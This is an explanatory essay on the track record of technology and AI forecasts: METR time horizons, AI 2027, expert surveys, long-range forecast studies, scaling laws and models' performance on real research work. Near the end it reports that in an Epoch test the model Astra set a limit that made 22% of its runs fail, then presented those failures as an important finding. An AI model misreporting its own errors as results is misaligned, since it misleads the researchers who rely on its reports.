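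The annual State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. With half marks for partly right forecasts, it scored 75% up to the 2024 edition on what the AI industry would do, but only 38% on each of investment and geopolitics. Many of the wrong forecasts were premature. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this forecast wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. These scores don't show whether the forecasters were overconfident, because they gave no probabilities and chose the questions themselves.

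### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasters who predicted AI progress in 2026 have mostly been too cautious so far. Several used the "time horizon" measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured in the hours a human expert would need.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a survey that opened on 20 April, when the record time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened and before it closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was most of the increase that both groups' medians implied by the end of the year.

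In January 2026, the longest time horizon of any AI model at a 50% success rate was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December, and Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, predicted 24 hours because progress might have sped up. In February, a new model reached about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too low and raised it to more than 100 hours.

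The new guess may be impossible to check. AI was improving faster than researchers could write harder tests, so METR had few tasks left that were difficult enough to measure it. METR's uncertainty range for the February model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Cotra had also made ten forecasts about particular achievements, giving five an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and five a 20% chance. If she was well calibrated, about five of the ten should happen. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). From the 80% list, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably made a simple story game. From the 20% list, she thought AI had proved results worthy of a top mathematics journal, although it might not have been able to write them up well enough to publish.

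Cotra judged that AI was reaching achievements 30% to 50% faster overall than she had expected. Progress was furthest ahead of her expectations in mathematics and about on schedule in logistics. AI had not organised a wedding, and she wasn't sure whether it could organise a child's birthday party. She points out that her choice of tasks may make AI look more capable than it is, because tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

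### Forecasts several years ahead

The most detailed recent multi-year forecast has so far predicted faster progress than occurred, though not by a large factor. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over the work of programmers and then of AI researchers during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project's own review of the first few months, found that progress on the quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast.

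By the summer they had raised their estimate to 70–90%, in AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some of the increase may come from dropping the old benchmark forecasts, including the slow one for SWE-bench. But they had also noticed real acceleration, writing in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI's ability to carry out coding tasks by itself had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months.

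Their clearest mistakes were about people and institutions. They expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects and make computing power a priority by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had. They also expected the public to care more about AI than polls showed.

Another long forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted AGI by 2027. According to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), three of the essay's eight major predictions were on track, four were unsettled, and one, that freely available models would fade away, was clearly wrong.

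These scores are provisional, and the people who graded *AI 2027* also wrote it. Both forecasts put their most dramatic events late in the period. A forecaster could be right about two years of benchmark scores and revenue and still be wrong about whether AI will then take over research.

### The moving date of human-level AI

Grace's surveys also included two questions about human-level AI: when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two questions should have nearly the same answer.

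| Survey | Median date for every task | Median date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The answers to these questions differed by about 70 to 100 years, far more than the dates moved between surveys. Many respondents evidently had no settled view and made one up when asked. Answers also depended on whether a question asked for a date or a probability. Levermore notes that in 2016, respondents who were asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, but those who were asked for the chance within 40 years said 30%.

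Predicted dates for AI have at least moved earlier, while those for fusion have moved later. Researchers' expected wait for AI that could do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, whereas a forecaster who always says "30 years" would show no decline. But the predicted date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, even though language models were improving quickly. It then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the year after ChatGPT appeared, so researchers seem to have reacted to events more than they anticipated them.

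Forecasting specialists were no steadier. The website Metaculus looked at 152 settled AI questions and found that its users' forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. On a question about a fairly weak form of general AI, however, Alexander records that their median date started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, and then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason. It fell sharply again in April 2022, when Google published a larger model that worked much as existing theory had predicted. Cotra's 2020 model for Open Philanthropy, based on the computing power of the brain, gave a median of 2052. Two years later she had changed it to 2040.

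Forecasters' record on benchmarks does not settle whose date for human-level AI to believe. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026), Eli Lifland notes that the AI Digest respondents had been about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI, which "would naively indicate" that 2030 is on track. But respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 had predicted the benchmarks just as well. Epoch AI found that they did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

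Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Lifland had a median date for AGI of about 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. They disagree mainly about how well a high benchmark score predicts an AI's ability to do the rest of people's work, and a year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle that.

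## What happens when both kinds of forecast are scored side by side?

The people who forecast spacecraft, fusion reactors, chips and AI were mostly different people answering different questions, and nobody scored them all by the same standard. A fair comparison would use the same forecasters, or at least the same scoring rule, across several fields, and a few studies come close to that.

### AI and climate technology in one tournament

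Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 172 questions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the organisers scored the forecasts on them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some of the 38 were about AI, and others were about technologies for limiting climate change.

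Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
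| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The median superforecaster expected 320,000 tonnes and the median expert expected 600,000, about 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

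Engineers already knew how to do both of these things in 2022. Chemists have split water with electricity since 1800, and companies were running small air-capture plants. Progress depended mostly on somebody paying to build more equipment and make it cheaper. But nobody in 2022 could have listed every step from existing language models to an Olympiad gold medal. The forecasters expected the technologies with a known path to advance sooner than they did, as spacecraft planners usually do, and expected AI, whose path was in dispute, to advance later than it did.

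Experts were more optimistic about their own fields than the superforecasters were. This optimism made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, and overall the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters' results are better evidence for comparing the fields, because the same people answered both sets of questions, while each field had different experts.

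Individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but even the median did not beat the formula that continued the trend.

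This is only a small test of the difference between the two kinds of technology. All four AI results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, and both climate results depended on governments and investors paying for new plants, so the six results are closer to two independent surprises, one in each field, than to six. We also can't tell which surprise was bigger, because there is no obvious way to compare a 9.7% probability with a forecast that was 32 times too high.

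### Computers did better than everything else

Older studies cover more fields. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) found that about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts for the year 2000 were right. Eight judges rated each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and Albright counted a forecast as right if it averaged 2 or better.

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including health, materials, defence, aerospace and the environment. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with at most about 50% in any other field. He thought this was because the cost of computing and communication was already falling steadily in 1967, so Kahn and Wiener had a trend to follow.

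Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the 100 forecasts on their main list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected about that many to come true. He points out that they gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations odds equivalent to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they should have thought the main list more likely than that. If he is right, Kahn and Wiener were somewhat overconfident about computers and badly overconfident about everything else.

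The best and worst forecasts seem at first to show that a known engineering path helps. The four that the judges rated best were cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. Computers, satellites and lasers all existed in 1967. Two of the four rated worst were about human hibernation, one for days and one for months, which nobody knew how to achieve.

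But another of the worst forecasts was that nuclear explosives would be used for jobs such as mining and excavation. The American government had already used one to dig a huge crater in Nevada in 1962. The explosion moved earth as intended, but it also spread radioactive dust, and there was little demand for excavation done this way even though engineers knew how to do it.

Each field also had few forecasts, about 11 if all nine fields were the same size. With nine right out of 11, the 95% range for the underlying success rate is about 52% to 95%, so the lead over a field that scored 50% could be partly luck.

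### Did the maturity of the technology matter?

The most direct test of whether a technology's maturity affects forecast accuracy comes from a company now called BryceTech, which scored old technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. Its first study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), looked for a relationship between accuracy and nine attributes of each forecast. These included the technology's maturity and complexity, according to New Space Economy, a website about the space industry.

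Only two of the nine factors made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts based on numbers did better than those based on opinion, and short-horizon forecasts did better than long-horizon ones. Maturity made no significant difference, which is a problem for the view that a known path makes forecasts more reliable.

One possible explanation is that maturity and horizon overlap. Forecasters probably give later dates for less mature technologies, so some of the effect of maturity could be attributed to horizon. Maturity is also only a rough guide to whether engineers know the remaining steps.

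The scoring rule could also have hidden a real difference. BryceTech counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was a success if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Under this rule, a spacecraft schedule that slipped by 20%, the average for readiness level 6, would count as a success, but one that slipped by 57%, the average for level 5, would not.

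We can apply the rule to the two hypothetical technologies from earlier, each forecast to arrive in 20 years. Path A has five known steps, and path B needs one idea. A forecast succeeds if the technology arrives 14 to 26 years after the forecast is made.

| Technology | Chance that the forecast succeeds |
|---|---|
| Path A, independent errors | 82% |
| Path A, errors correlated at 0.5 | 56% |
| Path A, correlated errors, but the work takes 28 years on average | 36% |
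| Path B, with an average wait of 20 years | 22% |

In the third row, the planners on path A commit the planning fallacy. Their bias removes more than half of path A's advantage over path B, because the rule combines bias and spread in one score.

Researchers would need about 160 forecasts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 36% and 22%. Fye and colleagues had about 300 in total, so their sample would have been barely large enough even if it were split evenly between the two kinds.

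They also found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, while numerical methods were best at predicting when events would happen. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than other forecasts, as in Albright's study, but their data did not show why.

The company then did a larger study for the same department. Analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy. Accuracy again varied with forecast horizon and method. The analysts tried to build a model to predict which forecasts would be accurate, but couldn't with the attributes they had recorded.

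### Forecasts of ten years or more

In 2018 Open Philanthropy paid the same company for a third study, which covered forecasts at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents using the same 30% rule. It included subjects other than technology but did not record maturity.

| Field | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
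| Demographics | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | About 30% |
| Economy | 91 | 18% |

Technology forecasts were nearly as accurate as population forecasts, which is surprising because most people who will be adults in the next 20 years have already been born. Accuracy varied more between documents than between fields. In NASA's *Outlook for Space*, 19 of the 28 forecasts succeeded, compared with 11 of 61 in a 1964 RAND report that relied mostly on expert opinion. NASA may have done better because spaceflight had a known path, or because it extrapolated numerical trends, the most accurate of the widely used methods in the study. One document of each kind isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

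Mullins found that forecasts did not become less accurate as they looked further ahead. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. In the study by Fye and colleagues, only 14% of forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded. The same company scored both sets of forecasts by the same rule, so the choice of documents seems to have made a large difference.

Forecasts in both studies were as likely to be too early as too late. This seems to contradict the record of spacecraft, which are nearly always late. But Mullins could calculate an error in years only for events that had already happened, which makes forecasts look less overoptimistic than they were. If a forecaster in 1964 predicted something for 1990 that still didn't exist in 2018, the forecast counted as a failure but not as a late arrival.

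Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* advises against drawing major conclusions from the Mullins study, which Open Philanthropy had funded. Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of roughly when something would first happen, so some forecasts were judged oddly. The study also compared success rates with random guessing, which would supposedly be right 21% of the time, but Open Philanthropy did not find that baseline convincing.

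### Weapons for 2020

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory reached a much more favourable view of long-range forecasting in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They collected 81 forecasts for about 2020, published between 1991 and 2000. Their five sources included an official Army project and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored each forecast between 0 and 1, based on whether the technology had reached technology readiness level 8, was on sale or was in use anywhere in the world.

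The average score was 0.76. Once again, forecasts about information technology did best.

| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in sight | 0.50 |

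The 38 forecasts about information technology averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical technology averaged 0.65. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004, or 0.035 on a stricter definition of a correct forecast). But these two groups don't correspond to technologies with a known engineering path and those that still need new ideas. Forecasts about guns and armoured vehicles, which rest on principles engineers have long understood, did worse than forecasts about cyber warfare, which was quite new in the 1990s.

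Kott and Perconti (2025) presented the result to NATO in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* as a reason to use such forecasts when planning research. Kott also thinks that physical performance can be easier to forecast than it looks. He calculated the greatest energy that soldiers, guns and tanks could direct at a target per second, for each kilogram of the whole system. This figure doubled about every 60 years from 1300 to the 1830s and about every 15 years since then (*The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, War on the Rocks). As with chips, new inventions kept replacing old ones without breaking the trend.

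### Why fast fields look easy to forecast

Kott and Perconti's success rate was more than five times the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for forecasts beyond ten years. Much of this gap probably comes from the scoring rules, though Kott and Perconti treated it as a difference in accuracy. Suppose somebody predicted in 1995 that armies would have a certain kind of drone in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success because the drone existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because it came more than seven and a half years early.

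Scoring rules like Kott and Perconti's favour fields that move quickly. A forecaster who says something will exist by 2020 isn't penalised if it arrives 15 years early, or if they fail to mention other technologies that arrive unexpectedly. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they didn't count missed technologies, and think missing one can be as serious as predicting one that never comes. Albright's rule had the same weakness, because his judges asked whether an innovation had arrived by 2000.

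This may be why computing looks so predictable in these studies, while AI looked so unpredictable in the 2022 tournament. The tournament's forecasters gave probabilities for particular scores and dates, so they lost accuracy when progress was faster than they expected. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, their low forecasts for AI benchmarks would have counted as correct, because AI well exceeded those levels. Their forecasts for hydrogen and air capture would still have been wrong, so AI would have looked like the more predictable field.

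Judges can also disagree about what a forecast meant. A 1964 forecast said that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984. The bazooka had existed since 1942, so Mullins's researchers assumed that they had misunderstood the forecast. In a more extreme case, a supporter of the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 86% of a list of 147 Kurzweil predictions had been correct or nearly so. Luu, a software engineer who scored several well-known futurists, checked the same list and put the figure at 7%.

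Even a clear success rate means little unless we know how hard the questions were. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100% in Luu's comparison, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. A fair comparison of forecasts about known-path and breakthrough-dependent technologies would therefore need questions of similar difficulty, or a simple baseline for forecasters to beat on each question.

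### Sorting technologies after the fact

People are also tempted to decide whether a technology had a known path only after seeing what happened to it. A project's steps look obvious once it succeeds, and people can usually name a missing idea if it fails. If fusion power had reached the grid in 1975, historians would probably say its path was known in 1955, since physicists understood the reaction and had already built fission plants. After the Navier–Stokes proof, people could similarly say the problem had never needed a conceptual breakthrough, although many of the experts surveyed in 2025 thought it did.

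Classifying technologies after their outcomes are known could create a difference in accuracy where none exists. Suppose forecasters give dates for 60 known-path technologies and 60 breakthrough-dependent ones, and half of each group arrive on time. A historian later moves ten of the late known-path technologies to the other group because they "turned out to need a breakthrough", and moves ten of the on-time breakthrough-dependent ones the other way because they "only needed engineering". Now 40 of the 60 known-path technologies were on time (67%), compared with 20 of the other 60 (33%). Known-path forecasts look twice as reliable, although the forecasters were equally accurate on both original groups.

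The examples from Albright's study are open to the same criticism. By 1967, doctors were already cooling patients for heart surgery, and an optimist could have listed steps from there to a few days of hibernation. It is easier to say now than it was then that satellite television had a known path and hibernation didn't.

Readiness levels are less vulnerable to this problem if someone records them at the start, as researchers tried to do in the spacecraft studies. But those studies covered only technologies that already worked in a laboratory. No study seems to have sorted a broad range of technologies in advance by whether engineers could list the remaining steps, and then compared forecast accuracy between the two groups.

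### A study that could settle it

Researchers could score both kinds of forecast side by side with existing methods. For each technology, two groups of engineers would separately try to list every remaining step. If both lists were complete and broadly agreed, the technology would count as known-path. If either list included an entry such as "find a material that can survive this", with no candidates to test, the technology would count as breakthrough-dependent. The researchers would publish the classification before anyone made a forecast and never change it.

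Other people would then forecast an 80% range for the date, cost or performance of each technology, using the same horizons for both groups. They would also state whether each forecast depended on a particular level of funding. Where past data existed, the researchers would add a simple trend extrapolation, since the tournament showed that even the median of many forecasters may not beat it.

The researchers would report bias and spread separately. Technologies that still didn't exist by the end of the study would stay in the sample, recorded as "later than the final date", so that the longest delays were still counted. Based on the calculation for path A and path B, the study might need 160 or more technologies of each kind. They would have to come from many fields, because technologies in the same field tend to speed up or slow down together.

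The main obstacle is time. Open Philanthropy points out that properly testing ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years. Sarma and colleagues propose frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, and it would be easy to add questions about rockets, batteries and reactors. But Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are good at forecasting near-term events may not be good at forecasting distant ones. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who did well on the short-term questions had much the same views about long-term risks as those who did badly.

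Researchers could also reuse old forecasts, such as Mullins's collection, which Open Philanthropy thinks might be worth judging again by other methods. The engineers who sorted the technologies would have to use only what people knew at the time of each forecast, which is hard for anyone who knows how things turned out.

The next questions from the 2022 tournament can be scored in 2030. They include the cost of green hydrogen, the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave Bostrom's affirmation a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%. There are too few technology questions for a full test, but someone could still sort the forecasts by whether the technology has a known engineering path before the results are known.

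## Does AI now have a known path?

Many of the remaining steps to AGI could be ordinary engineering, such as building larger data centres, training bigger models and writing more problems for them to practise on. People disagree about whether AGI also requires advances that nobody knows how to schedule, such as finding a way for a model to learn on the job. Those who think ordinary engineering is enough base their view mainly on how regular AI progress has been.

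### A formula for training error

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss falls along a smooth curve as researchers use bigger models, more text and more computation. Ten times as much computation lowered the loss by about 11%.

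Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a more detailed formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it learns from. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited text. Doubling the parameters cuts the second term by 21%, and doubling the text cuts the third by 18%.

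DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. Most of the avoidable error (0.251) came from a shortage of text. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens with about the same computation. The formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most tests.

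In 2023, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. NASA's readiness levels require the same kind of match between calculations and test results. Sarma and colleagues consider the regularity of scaling laws one of the few inputs to AGI forecasts that provide real predictive information.

The formula's details have changed more than its general shape. Kaplan's team advised spending most extra computation on larger models, but Hoffmann's team found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI found that the numbers Hoffmann's team had published didn't fit the team's own data well, and estimated new ones.

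### Tasks that take a person a week

Buyers care about what a model can do rather than its loss, so forecasters also need a measure of capability. The best known is METR's time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation times paid professionals doing tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to each model's results to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%.

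A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

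When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months more recently. The best model at the time had a horizon of about one hour. The table extends both rates by 21 months.

| | Time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 8 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 38 hours |
| Reported result | About a working week |

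The faster extrapolation was almost exactly right, while the forecast from the longer record was about five times too low. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

METR added much longer tasks in November and described the results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is well above the 24 hours Cotra originally forecast for the end of the year, but below the 100 hours she later expected.

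At the new rate, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months, in mid-2028. At the old seven-month rate, it would take until early 2030. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume AGI is a long way off should reconsider once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. On the current trend, AI could reach that point in the first half of 2027.

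The doubling time is less reliable than it looks, though. METR has changed its tasks over time, and it only has estimates of how long some of the longer ones take people. A doubling also may not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

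The best models passed through the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration in those years. It can't explain the growth from about five hours in January 2026 to a working week in November.

### Research without help

AI companies also measure how well AI does their own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's November 2026 estimates of how often its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, completed research tasks without human help.

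| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of tasks they could do at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, which fits METR's trend. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the improvement may not all come from better models.

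However, the level was much lower than METR's. OpenAI's agents completed about half of the three-hour tasks that staff gave them, whereas the best models had a horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks. The two measures aren't equivalent, partly because OpenAI counted only tasks that needed no human intervention. But METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than real work. They come with complete instructions and a computer can check the result, while most jobs depend on other people and on unwritten knowledge.

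Success also varied with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. High-level planning was a small part of their work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared how fast people worked with a newer AI model and an older one. Participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task on which progress is easy to measure. A separate METR study, much of it redacted, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress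 at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI that could do research would change what counts as a known path. If a company could run thousands of AI researchers capable of coming up with new ideas, it could find those ideas partly by paying for more computing. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought, with some uncertainty, that the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

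### Why lower error doesn't predict new abilities

The scaling formula would predict a model's loss at 100 times today's computation, but not whether that model could run a laboratory. Small improvements in loss can go with large improvements in ability. Chinchilla's predicted loss was only 3% lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the MMLU benchmark, compared with Gopher's 60%.

Suppose a model has to get all ten steps of a task right. If its accuracy on each step is 80%, it will complete the task 11% of the time. At 95%, it will succeed 60% of the time. The steady improvement on each step looks like a sudden new ability to anyone who sees only the final result. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues gave this explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). It is encouraging for forecasters because it suggests that the underlying progress is smooth.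 To use it, though, they would need to know how many steps a task has and how accuracy on each step depends on loss, which nobody knows for most jobs.

Even ordinary tests can be hard to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho gathered existing data and found that scores on practical tasks closely followed a simple scaling law only 39% of the time, and that small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Some companies have done better with tests they chose themselves. In 2024 Meta used much smaller models to predict its largest Llama 3 model's score on a set of school science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

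Engineers can calculate a model's loss in advance, but for most abilities they have to extrapolate from past results. METR's time horizon forecast, for example, extends a trend in results plotted against release dates, and no theory explains why the length of tasks that models can complete should double every few months.

### The ideas that may be missing

Many AI researchers think that scaling won't be enough to produce AGI. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of all respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder reported in 2026 that a growing number of researchers considered language models a dead end and wanted new architectures.

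The survey is better evidence that something is missing than that AGI is far away, because it included no question about how hard the missing part would be to find. It is also unclear what counted as a current approach, since AI companies had only just begun to train models to reason. Experts have also recently underestimated what existing methods could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert on LEAP's panel expected a best score of 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after LEAP's survey closed.

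The doubters' specific claims are easier to check. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that errors would prevent language models from doing long tasks. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and mistakes are permanent, a task with 500 steps will succeed less than 1% of the time. But models can now detect and correct many of their mistakes, and they finish tasks that take a person a week. LeCun's objection has failed, at least for tasks on which a model can test its own work.

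ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests another common claim, that models only repeat patterns from their training and can't learn to deal with something new. It uses unfamiliar games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9%. It also quotes Greg Kamradt of the foundation, who said that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI ran the test with software that preserved the model's reasoning between moves, which older models had not had, according to MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools. The foundation regards the result as a real advance but not proof of general intelligence.

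Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, is harder to dismiss. Astra keeps what it learns during a game in a temporary record of that game, and its parameters don't change. A new employee gets better at a job with experience, but a model that has done the same job for months has to rely on notes and on whatever its developers include in the next round of training. In 2026, Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind still counted learning from experience among the missing abilities. Better notes and longer records may be a good enough substitute, but nobody has shown that they are.

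Models are also still weak at judgement. METR's November update included tasks without a checkable answer. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it tested models on its own work, which includes planning research and designing charts. In October 2026, the two best models' work met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean AI was 65% of the way to replacing anyone (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended ones. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low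 that 22% of its runs couldn't produce an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

In November, Epoch tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that scored highest on benchmarks overall. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the employee standard. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

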